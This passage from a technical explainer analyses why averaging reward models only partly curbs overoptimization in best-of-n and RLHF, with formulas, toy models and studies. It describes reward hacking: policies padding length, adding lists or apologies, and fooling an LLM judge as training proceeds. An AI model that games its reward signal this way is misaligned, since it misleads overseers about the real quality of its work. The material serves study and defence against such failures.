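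A verdict correlation could also be too high because some comparisons are harder than others. Take two reward models with unrelated score errors. Suppose half of all comparisons are so close that each model gets 40% of them wrong, and neither model errs on the other half. Each is then wrong 20% of the time overall, and both are wrong together 8% of the time, which gives their verdicts a correlation of 0.25. Difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, seems to explain little of the correlation in Kohli's data. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement.

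The résumé ratings are the closest match to reward scores, but they come from general-purpose models rating job applicants. Reward models in an ensemble often have more in common than the models in these studies, because developers tend to train them on the same comparisons and sometimes start them from the same language model. Their ρ could well be higher. The studies give good reason to expect a sizeable positive correlation, but a developer who needs a value for ρ has to measure it on their own ensemble.

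### Measuring ρ for a set of reward models

To measure ρ, a developer needs several responses to each of many prompts and a trusted quality label for every response. The responses should come from the policy that the reward models will score. After putting the scores and labels on a common scale, the developer subtracts the label from each model's score to get its error. Then, for each model and each prompt, the developer subtracts the model's average error over the responses to that prompt. Call what remains d. With N prompts and m responses to each, the covariance of models j and k is

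(sum of d_j × d_k over all responses)/(N(m − 1))

Setting j equal to k gives a model's own variance. The average covariance between different models is an estimate of a², the shared part, and dividing it by the average variance gives ρ.

Subtracting within each prompt matters because best-of-n sampling compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

| Response | Error of Model 1 | Error of Model 2 | Average error |
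|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Prompt A, second | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Prompt B, first | −1.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Prompt B, second | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Within each prompt, the two models' errors have a correlation of −1. Their average overrates both answers to Prompt A by 2 points and underrates both answers to Prompt B by 2 points, so it always ranks the two answers to a prompt correctly. Across all four rows, however, the errors have a correlation of 0.88, which misleadingly suggests that averaging the models is nearly useless. Pooling prompts can also make averaging look more useful than it is. If one model overrates every answer to a prompt and the other underrates every answer to it, the pooled correlation can hide errors that both models make on particular responses.

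Differences between prompts can be large in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between these scores and reference labels was 0.47 across all prompts but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, and they don't help to choose among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response with the highest score gave only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg compared one judge with labels, so neither correlation is a value of ρ, but mixing prompts also affects correlations between the errors of two judges.

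The labels need to come from a source that does not share the reward models' errors, such as a program that runs the code in a response or an expert with time to check it. If they come from the same hurried raters who supplied the training comparisons, the raters' preference for confident answers counts as quality, and the estimate of ρ leaves out an error that every model makes. Random noise in the labels instead makes the models' errors look more alike than they are. The number of prompts matters too. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 items, but he had right and wrong verdicts, and a sample of that size could easily miss rare errors that all the models share.

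## Choosing the response with the highest average score

The response with the highest average score tends to have a positive error, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the variance v of the averaged error determines how much of the chosen response's score is error. If either condition fails, choosing from more responses can produce a worse one, and averaging more models sometimes makes quality fall faster.

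### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the quality q of the base policy's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is R = q + e, where the averaged error e also follows a bell curve, with variance v, and is independent of q.

To find the quality one should expect at a given score, subtract a multiple of the score from the quality, leaving q − kR, and choose k so that this remainder is uncorrelated with R. The covariance of q with R is 1, because e is unrelated to q, and the variance of R is 1 + v. The covariance of the remainder with R is therefore 1 − k(1 + v), which is zero when k = 1/(1 + v). Two quantities that jointly follow a bell curve are independent if they are uncorrelated, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Hence

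expected quality given R = R/(1 + v)

Gao and colleagues derived this formula for a single reward model. Averaging several models changes only v. Four models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 have v = 0.625. A response with an average score of 2 then has an expected quality of 1.23 and an expected error of 0.77.

The real share of a score also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In general, it is the variance of quality divided by the sum of that variance and v. A strong policy may write responses of similar quality, with a variance of only 0.25. Only 29% of a high score from the same four models would then be real, instead of 62%, so the score would need a much larger discount.

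### Picking the best of 16 responses

The largest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1 is 1.766 on average. The scores R have a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 1.766 × √(1 + v). Dividing by 1 + v gives its average quality, 1.766/√(1 + v). The score therefore overstates quality by 1.766 × v/√(1 + v) on average.

The table applies these formulas with σ² = 1. The last column shows how many responses the ensemble would have to choose from to match a perfect judge choosing from 16.

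| Reward models | v | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 97 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 40 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 26 |
| Perfect judge | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 16 |

When the models' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, going from four models to an unlimited number improves the quality of the chosen response by only 0.06. Replacing the four models with four whose errors are independent improves it by 0.19.

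### Why the overstatement grows with n

The chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among n draws, about n·e^(−t²/2) exceed t, and this number drops to one when t = √(2 log n). The largest of n draws is therefore roughly √(2 log n). This estimate is too high for small n (for 16 draws it gives 2.35, while the average maximum is 1.77), and it becomes accurate only slowly as n grows.

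The averaged errors have a standard deviation of √v, so the largest error among n responses is roughly √(2v log n). Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overstatement cannot exceed this amount. In the bell-curve model, the average overstatement grows at the same rate but is only √(v/(1 + v)) times this limit, because the response with the largest error usually doesn't have the highest score. For v = 0.625, the factor is 0.62.

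The overstatement always equals v times the winner's quality, so the two grow together. With four models at ρ = 0.5, going from best-of-16 to best-of-1,000 raises the overstatement from 0.87 to 1.59 and the winner's quality from 1.39 to 2.54. A perfect judge choosing among 1,000 responses would reach 3.24, and the four models would need more than 30,000 responses to match that. In this model, shared error greatly increases the number of responses needed to reach a given quality, but choosing from more responses never lowers the winner's quality.

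Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the formula. They observed a fall in quality, so real errors must violate at least one of the model's assumptions.

### When the error depends on quality

One assumption was that the error is independent of quality. Let h be the covariance between the averaged error and quality. Since quality has a variance of 1, h is also the number of points by which the error changes, on average, for each extra point of quality. The covariance of q with R is now 1 + h, and the variance of R is 1 + v + 2h, so

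expected quality given R = R × (1 + h)/(1 + v + 2h)

The slope is negative when h is below −1, meaning the error falls by more than a point for every point that quality rises. A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so this requires √v to be greater than 1, which means the typical error must be larger than the typical difference in quality.

Averaging doesn't help here, because the averaged error's h is the average of the individual models' values. If every model has h = −1.2, the ensemble does too. Suppose that each model's error is −1.2q plus an independent part with a variance of 1.06. If one model scores 16 responses, the highest-scoring response has an average quality of −0.34, which is worse than a random response. With four models, the average quality falls to −0.64. With infinitely many models, the independent parts average to zero, so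 the average score is −0.2q and the ensemble always picks the worst of the 16 responses, which has an average quality of −1.77.

A developer would probably notice a reward model this bad, because it would pick the better of two responses only 44% of the time. A reward model can also rank ordinary responses well and fail only among the highest scores, which is harder to notice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe when that matters. Let Q(u) be the average quality of a response that outscores a share u of the base policy's responses. For the winner of best-of-n, u has the density n·u^(n−1), as in the KL calculation, so the winner's average quality is

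∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

Gui and colleagues prove that the expected true quality of the chosen response can fall as the number of sampled responses, n, grows only if expected true quality falls as the score rises over some range of scores. The location of that range determines the n at which the harm appears. When n is 64, the chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, but those responses have only 1% of the weight in an average over all responses.

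### When bad responses have the more variable errors

Q can fall near the top even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, because it is enough for bad responses to have more variable errors than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls towards zero. Setting the two approximate maxima equal,

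μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

gives a turnover at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Yano and colleagues call this a leading-order estimate of where incorrect answers catch up, not the exact best n.

Their formula can be applied to an ensemble by splitting each variance into a shared part and an idiosyncratic part. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average. The shared error has a variance of 0.25 on correct answers and 1 on incorrect ones, perhaps because wrong answers differ more in how convincing they look. The idiosyncratic error has a variance of 1 on both kinds of answer. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the ensembles perform roughly as follows.

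| Reward models | Picks the correct answer from one correct and one incorrect | Picks a correct answer in best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 60% |
| Four | 78% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 81% | 10% |

The unlimited ensemble is the best of the three at comparing two answers, so a test on pairs would rank it first, but it is the worst at choosing among 1,000. The shared errors are larger on incorrect answers than on correct ones. Idiosyncratic noise partly hides this difference because it adds the same variance to both, and averaging removes the noise but leaves the shared errors. The formula puts the turnover, n*, at about 300 answers for one model, 19 for four and 7 for an unlimited number. These values are too low in this example, since the single model still does better than chance at 1,000, but larger ensembles do turn over sooner.

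*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which the best responses are scored without error. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero on all others. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, selecting for ever higher scores would raise expected quality without limit. In the counterexample, expected quality instead returns to 0, the average of the base policy, as the selected scores rise. Very high scores then almost always belong to ordinary responses with large errors, because an error with a standard deviation of 2 reaches 8 far more often than quality does.

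Gui and colleagues prove a general version for quality that has an upper and a lower limit. If the error follows a bell curve whose spread depends on quality, best-of-n converges, as n grows, to the quality at which the spread is largest. If that quality is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. In four of the simulations where errors were largest on the worst responses, quality fell well before n reached 512. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations of quality, to below that of random choice. In one of the simulations where quality fell, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

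In theory, stricter selection can lower the expected quality of the selected option without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality. Very large errors are more common among worse options in this example, but measuring the mean and variance of the error at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

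Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a program could check, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at best-of-2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by best-of-32. Three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, got worse as soon as there was more than one response to choose from. The study tested single models, not ensembles, and 32 responses are too few to rule out failures with more responses in the other 59 combinations.

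### When very large errors are common

The other assumption was that the errors follow a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In the simplest kind, a power law, that probability is about C·t^(−α) for large t, where α is called the tail exponent. With α = 3, errors above 20 are one eighth as common as errors above 10. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, errors of either size practically never occur.

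Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, model a score as the sum of quality and an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

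A high total most likely comes from the least rare combination of quality and error. Suppose quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, and measure the rarity of a value by the negative logarithm of its probability density. Under a bell curve with variance 1, the rarity of a value x is x²/2, leaving out a constant. A response could reach a total of 8 with 4 points each of quality and error, for a combined rarity of 16, or with 8 points of one and 0 of the other, for a rarity of 32. High-scoring responses therefore tend to have some of each. For a heavy-tailed distribution with rarity √x, the even split has a rarity of 4 and the uneven split 2.8, so high-scoring responses tend to have an extreme value of either quality or error and an ordinary value of the other. If large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, the extreme value is nearly always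 the error.

Thomas and Kwa also show that when the error is independent of quality, selection can't do worse on average than a random choice, so at worst, selecting from 1,000 responses gives no average improvement. But they show that an error that depends on quality can make the result worse than random, even when the error averages zero at every level of quality.

Errors with exactly exponential tails lie in between, and Gui and colleagues find that quality then rises to a plateau, provided that it has an upper limit. In their simulations with power-law errors, quality rose and later fell whenever the tail exponent was 6 or less. With an exponent of 30, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. A test with a few hundred responses can therefore miss the fall.

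### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers rely on the KL penalty, weighted by β, to limit how far a policy can exploit the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit fails if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score while staying within the limit.

Such a policy makes responses with scores above some high threshold t more common and leaves everything else nearly unchanged. If it writes them with probability c/t, they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

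(c/t) × log((c/t)/P(score above t))

When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by a fixed amount by occasionally writing responses that score above a high threshold t. The KL divergence from the original model that this requires shrinks towards zero as t rises, because the policy can write such responses less often in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm of their rarity under the original model grows more slowly than t. Suppose the original model's scores exceed t with probability t⁻³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, compared with 1.8 nats for best-of-16. A policy that writes responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gets the same gain with 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve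 with variance 1, raising the average by 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

The other 99% of the responses are as good as before, so quality hardly changes if the extreme scores are due to error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

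Training will not necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow during training, and that quality might grow too. They are more worried when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target. In that case, once the average score is high, the policy can gain more by making rare errors larger, even if quality falls somewhat, than by improving its ordinary responses. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the catastrophic result.

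Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They had both score 30,000 random strings of tokens, the units of text that language models process, and had Starling score 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to a bell curve, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts. Llama was so unlikely to write this string that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama's usual output and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

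These results suggest light tails but do not prove them, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings and Kwa and colleagues measured scores instead of errors. Light tails alone would not make selection safe. Kwa and colleagues attribute the falling quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments mainly to errors that depend on quality, because light-tailed, independent errors could not have produced it. They also allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

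The shape of the scores may be a poor guide to when selection will fail. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations of task and reward model would go wrong, the spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing, while labels for the high-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted the failures well. However, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it selects, which improved on fixed rules in its experiments.

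### What averaging does to heavy tails

Suppose J models have independent errors, each with a probability of C·t^(−α) of exceeding a large value t. For the average to exceed t, the sum must exceed Jt. By far the most likely way for this to happen is that one model supplies nearly all of it, since two large errors on the same response are much rarer than one. Any of the J models could be the one, and its error has to exceed Jt, so

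P(average error above t) ≈ J × C·(Jt)^(−α) = J^(1−α) × C·t^(−α)

Averaging J reward models multiplies the probability of a large error by J^(1−α) and leaves the tail exponent α unchanged. Averaging four models divides this probability by 16 when α = 3, but only by 2 when α = 1.5. When α is below 1, averaging makes large errors more common.

Averaging helps far more when the errors follow a bell curve. If each error has a variance of 1, a single model's error exceeds 3 about once in 740 responses, while the average of four independent errors exceeds 3 about once in a billion. The probability falls by a factor of more than a million instead of 16, and this factor grows with the threshold t.

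If the errors follow a bell curve, an average of four models has to score about n⁴ responses before its largest error matches that of a single model on n responses. For n = 1,000, that is a trillion responses. If the errors have heavy tails with an exponent of 3, the average has to score only 16 times as many responses as the single model, or 16,000.

A developer who looks only at the variance v can therefore misjudge which errors matter. For example, eight models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 have v = 0.5625, of which the shared error accounts for 0.5 and the idiosyncratic errors for 0.0625. Suppose the shared error follows a bell curve and the idiosyncratic errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 3. The shared error then exceeds 2.2 in one response in 1,000, while the averaged idiosyncratic error exceeds only a little over 1 equally often,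 so the shared error matters more, as the variances suggest. At one response in a million, the threshold is 3.4 for the shared error and 10 for the averaged idiosyncratic error. The two thresholds are about equal at one response in 20,000, which is within the range of n that Gao and colleagues tested. For rarer responses, the idiosyncratic errors that averaging was supposed to remove dominate again.

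El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component, so one reward model with heavy-tailed errors is enough to make the average's errors heavy-tailed. If seven models have bell-curve errors and the eighth has a tail exponent of 3, the average still has a tail exponent of 3. Errors of a given large size are 512 times rarer in the average than in the eighth model alone, but they do occur. If the eighth model overrates some strange response by 80 points, that response's average score rises by 10, and it beats every ordinary response even though the other seven models scored it correctly. If the error that the models share is heavy-tailed, averaging does not reduce its tail at all.

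The result about the KL penalty also holds for ensembles, since it requires only that the tail stay heavy. With a single model whose tail exponent is 3, a policy could raise its average score by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With the average of eight such models with independent errors, the same gain would require 0.19 nats.

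## Optimizing beyond the responses the reward models were trained on

After enough reinforcement learning, many of the policy's responses may be unlike any in the reward models' training comparisons. The reward models still score these responses by extending the patterns they learned from ordinary ones. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to extend the same patterns, so their average can be badly wrong on the new responses even if it was accurate on the old ones.

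### How a small shared error becomes a large one

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The reward model is trained on the base policy's responses, then scores responses from a policy that moves further from the base policy with every update.

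In an invented example, eight reward models all give an undeserved bonus of 0.3 points per standard deviation of length, measured among the base policy's responses. Each model also makes idiosyncratic errors with a variance of 0.91. On the base policy's responses, the shared error has a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, so each model's error variance is 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors, ρ, is 0.09. Averaging the eight models then reduces error variance as much as averaging 4.9 independent ones, and a developer who measured this would have good reason to trust the average.

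Training against the ensemble average makes responses longer. Suppose they end up 8 units longer on average and their lengths vary three times as widely. Every model now overrates the average response by 2.4 points, and so does the ensemble. Although the reward models have not changed, their shared error has a variance of 0.81 among the new responses, so ρ is 0.47 and the eight models are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones.

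Measuring ρ again on the new responses would show the rise to 0.47 but not the 2.4 points, because the estimate subtracts each model's average error on a prompt. That makes sense for choosing among responses from one policy. But a developer who trains a policy also needs to know whether it is better than the base policy, and an error on all of its responses affects that comparison in full. If training made every response equally long, the length error would add nothing to ρ, but every model would still overrate every response.

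*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until the run collapsed.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how much a judge's errors can grow when small policies train against it on school-level maths problems. The judge, a language model, saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct solutions. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions before training and 47% late in training. For an 8-billion-parameter judge from another company, the figure rose from 28% to 76%.

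For the same reason, the limit on overstatement from the previous section, √(2v log n), does not automatically carry over to training. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new response stay centred on zero and no more spread out than before, whatever the search has found. They warn that this condition can fail when the policy is changing.

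### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

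Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted numbers. Both curves rise from zero, peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. It is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very near the base policy. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

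They connect α and β with two forms of Goodhart's law. The smaller model's own score rises roughly in proportion to d. If its errors were only independent noise, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but more slowly, because noise accounts for a fixed share of any high score. They therefore attribute the difference between the slope of the smaller model's score and α to regressional Goodhart. The β term bends the gold score's curve downwards. They attribute most of this term to extremal Goodhart, because the relationship between the two scores breaks down on responses far from the training data.

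Larger reward models had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped by limiting the loss of gold score far from the base policy. Training reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold score, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

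These curves average over many prompts, and results on a single prompt are less regular. One prompt was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one that a reward model with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

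The gold model, which stands in for human judges, also makes mistakes. When it shares a mistake with a smaller reward model, responses that exploit the mistake count as better. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real training. If people judged the responses instead, quality could peak earlier.

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty made training settle closer to the base policy, much like stopping early. At a given distance from the base policy, it raised the smaller model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the gap between them was wider. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

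### A toy model of averaging under a KL budget

Gao and colleagues optimized against one reward model at a time. The following toy model uses invented numbers to illustrate how averaging reward models could change such a curve.

Each response has a useful feature x, a feature s that all the reward models reward, such as length, and features u₁ to u_J, where only model j rewards u_j. Under the base policy, all of these are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Model j gives the score

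r_j = x + a·s + b·u_j

and the true quality is

q = x − (κ/2)(s² + u₁² + … + u_J²)

The number κ sets how harmful extreme features are. The harm grows with the square of the feature, so it is slight near zero. The features s and u_j add a variance of v = a² + b²/J to the average score, which is also the formula for the variance of the averaged error. Every model's score omits the squared terms, so they are another shared error, which v does not include.

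The next step is to find the policy with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. The policy that maximizes a score minus a KL penalty multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential function of its score (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). Here the factor is e^(τR), where R is the average score and τ measures the optimization pressure. Multiplying a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1 by e^(mx) moves its centre to m and does not change its spread. Optimization therefore moves the average of x to τ, the average of s to τa and the average of each u_j to τb/J.

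Moving such a bell curve by m costs m²/2 nats. Adding up the costs for all the features gives the total KL budget D:

D = τ²(1 + a² + b²/J)/2 = τ²(1 + v)/2, so τ = √(2D/(1 + v))

The true gain over the base policy is the rise in x minus the extra harm from the other features:

gain = τ − (κ/2)(τ²a² + J × τ²b²/J²) = τ − κvτ²/2

It peaks at τ = 1/(κv), where it equals 1/(2κv), and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The first three rows of the table use a² = b² = κ = 0.5, so ρ = 0.5. The last row uses a = 0 and b² = 1, so each model's variance is the same but none of it is shared.

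| Reward models | v | Highest gain | KL at highest gain | Gain at 1 nat | Gain at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.53 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12 | 0.99 | 1.83 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 4.0 | 40 | 1.16 | 3.66 |

With these values, the highest gain equals the effective number of models. Increasing the number of correlated models from four to infinity raises the highest gain by 0.4, while making the four models independent raises it by 2.4. The choice of ensemble matters little at 1 nat. At 20 nats, optimizing against one model leaves the policy worse than before training, while optimizing against the ensembles still improves it.

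Averaging delays the fall in quality but does not prevent it. Even with an unlimited number of correlated models, at 48 nats the policy is no better than the base policy. A developer could not see the peak in quality from the scores, because the average score rises by τ(1 + v) and keeps rising after the peak. At the peak for four correlated models, the average score has risen by 5.2 points and true quality by 1.6.

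As a function of d, the gain is d(α − βd), where α = √(2/(1 + v)) and β = κv/(1 + v). Gao and colleagues fitted the same form for best-of-n, but the toy model has this form because it uses a squared loss, so the match is not evidence for the model. The model does agree with their interpretation of α and β, since κ, the harm from extreme responses, appears only in β. With ρ = 0.5, going from one reward model to an unlimited number lowers β from 0.25 to 0.17.

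The result also depends on the shared and idiosyncratic features being equally harmful. If only s were harmful, the highest gain would be 1/(2κa²) for any number of models, which is 2.0 with these values. Averaging would then help only by letting the policy reach that gain with less KL divergence.

### Adding scores under a fixed KL penalty

Write λ for the weight of the KL penalty, to keep it apart from the fitted β. Training against the sum of J scores maximizes

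sum − λ × KL = J × [average − (λ/J) × KL]

Adding J scores instead of averaging them has the same effect as dividing λ by J, because multiplying the whole objective by J does not change which policy is best.

In the toy model, training against the average score with a penalty of λ gives τ = 1/λ. For the four correlated models, the highest gain in true quality is 1.6 points, which occurs at λ = 0.3125, where τ is 3.2 and the KL divergence is 8.3 nats. If the developer adds the scores instead of averaging them and keeps the same λ, τ rises to 12.8 and the KL divergence to 133 nats, sixteen times as much. True quality falls to 12.8 points below the base policy, even though the reward models and their errors are the same in both runs.

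A developer who compares one reward model with a sum of four at the same λ is also comparing two very different amounts of optimization, and may blame the ensemble for damage that the weaker penalty caused. Averaging the scores or multiplying λ by J, the number of reward models, avoids this problem.

Some training methods remove the difference between adding and averaging. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every score by J then has no effect, so adding and averaging lead to identical training. Wang used GRPO.

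### Ensembles of real reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging real reward models prevents overoptimization. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. A pretraining ensemble combined five models from different pretraining runs, and a fine-tuning ensemble combined five from the same pretraining run.

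The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two from different runs did so 40% of the time.

The chosen responses also scored lower under other reward models than under the one that chose them. With best-of-64, the model that chose the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35.

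Averaging reward models helped, but their size mattered more. A larger T5 reward model judged the best of 64 summaries against a summary from the base policy. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time using a single model, 87.3% using a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% using a pretraining ensemble. With the smallest, the figures were 68.5%, 70.0% and 72.1%, so one large model did far better than an average of five small ones.

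Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the base policy than best-of-n did, and some policies got worse. The table shows the larger model's scores for assistants trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles use a plain average. A smaller λ means more optimization.

| KL penalty λ | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
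| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pattern resembles the toy model's. The three options are almost equal under a strong penalty but far apart under a weak one. The pretraining ensemble reaches a higher peak and takes longer to decline, but eventually does. At the largest size, quality was still rising at λ = 0.025 for all three.

The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the policies trained against the largest reward models. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, and win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. The team was more negative about ensembles than *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which relied on synthetic labels.

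With reward models of the middle size, training changed what the policies wrote. In the comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of responses were lists. After training, about half of the answers were lists when the score came from a pretraining ensemble, or from any of three of its five members alone. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long as before, although preferred summaries in the comparisons were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest stretch of text the summaries shared with the original post also doubled. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

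Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a developer checking the comparisons would have found no bias towards lists. The reward models' bias may have come from pretraining, or from something that lists have in common with good answers. Using five different pretraining seeds did not remove it.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier research on ensembles. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree, as they should, about cases near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data. Far from that data, they can agree too much because they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

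### How disagreement grows while shared failures persist

Reward models can increasingly disagree during policy training and still share the errors that matter most. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the summarization policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and for reward models from different pretraining runs. Yet the policy's summaries kept getting longer whichever reward model scored them.

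Errors specific to each reward model can grow as the policy moves away from the responses in the training comparisons, partly because those comparisons do not determine how a model should score unusual responses.

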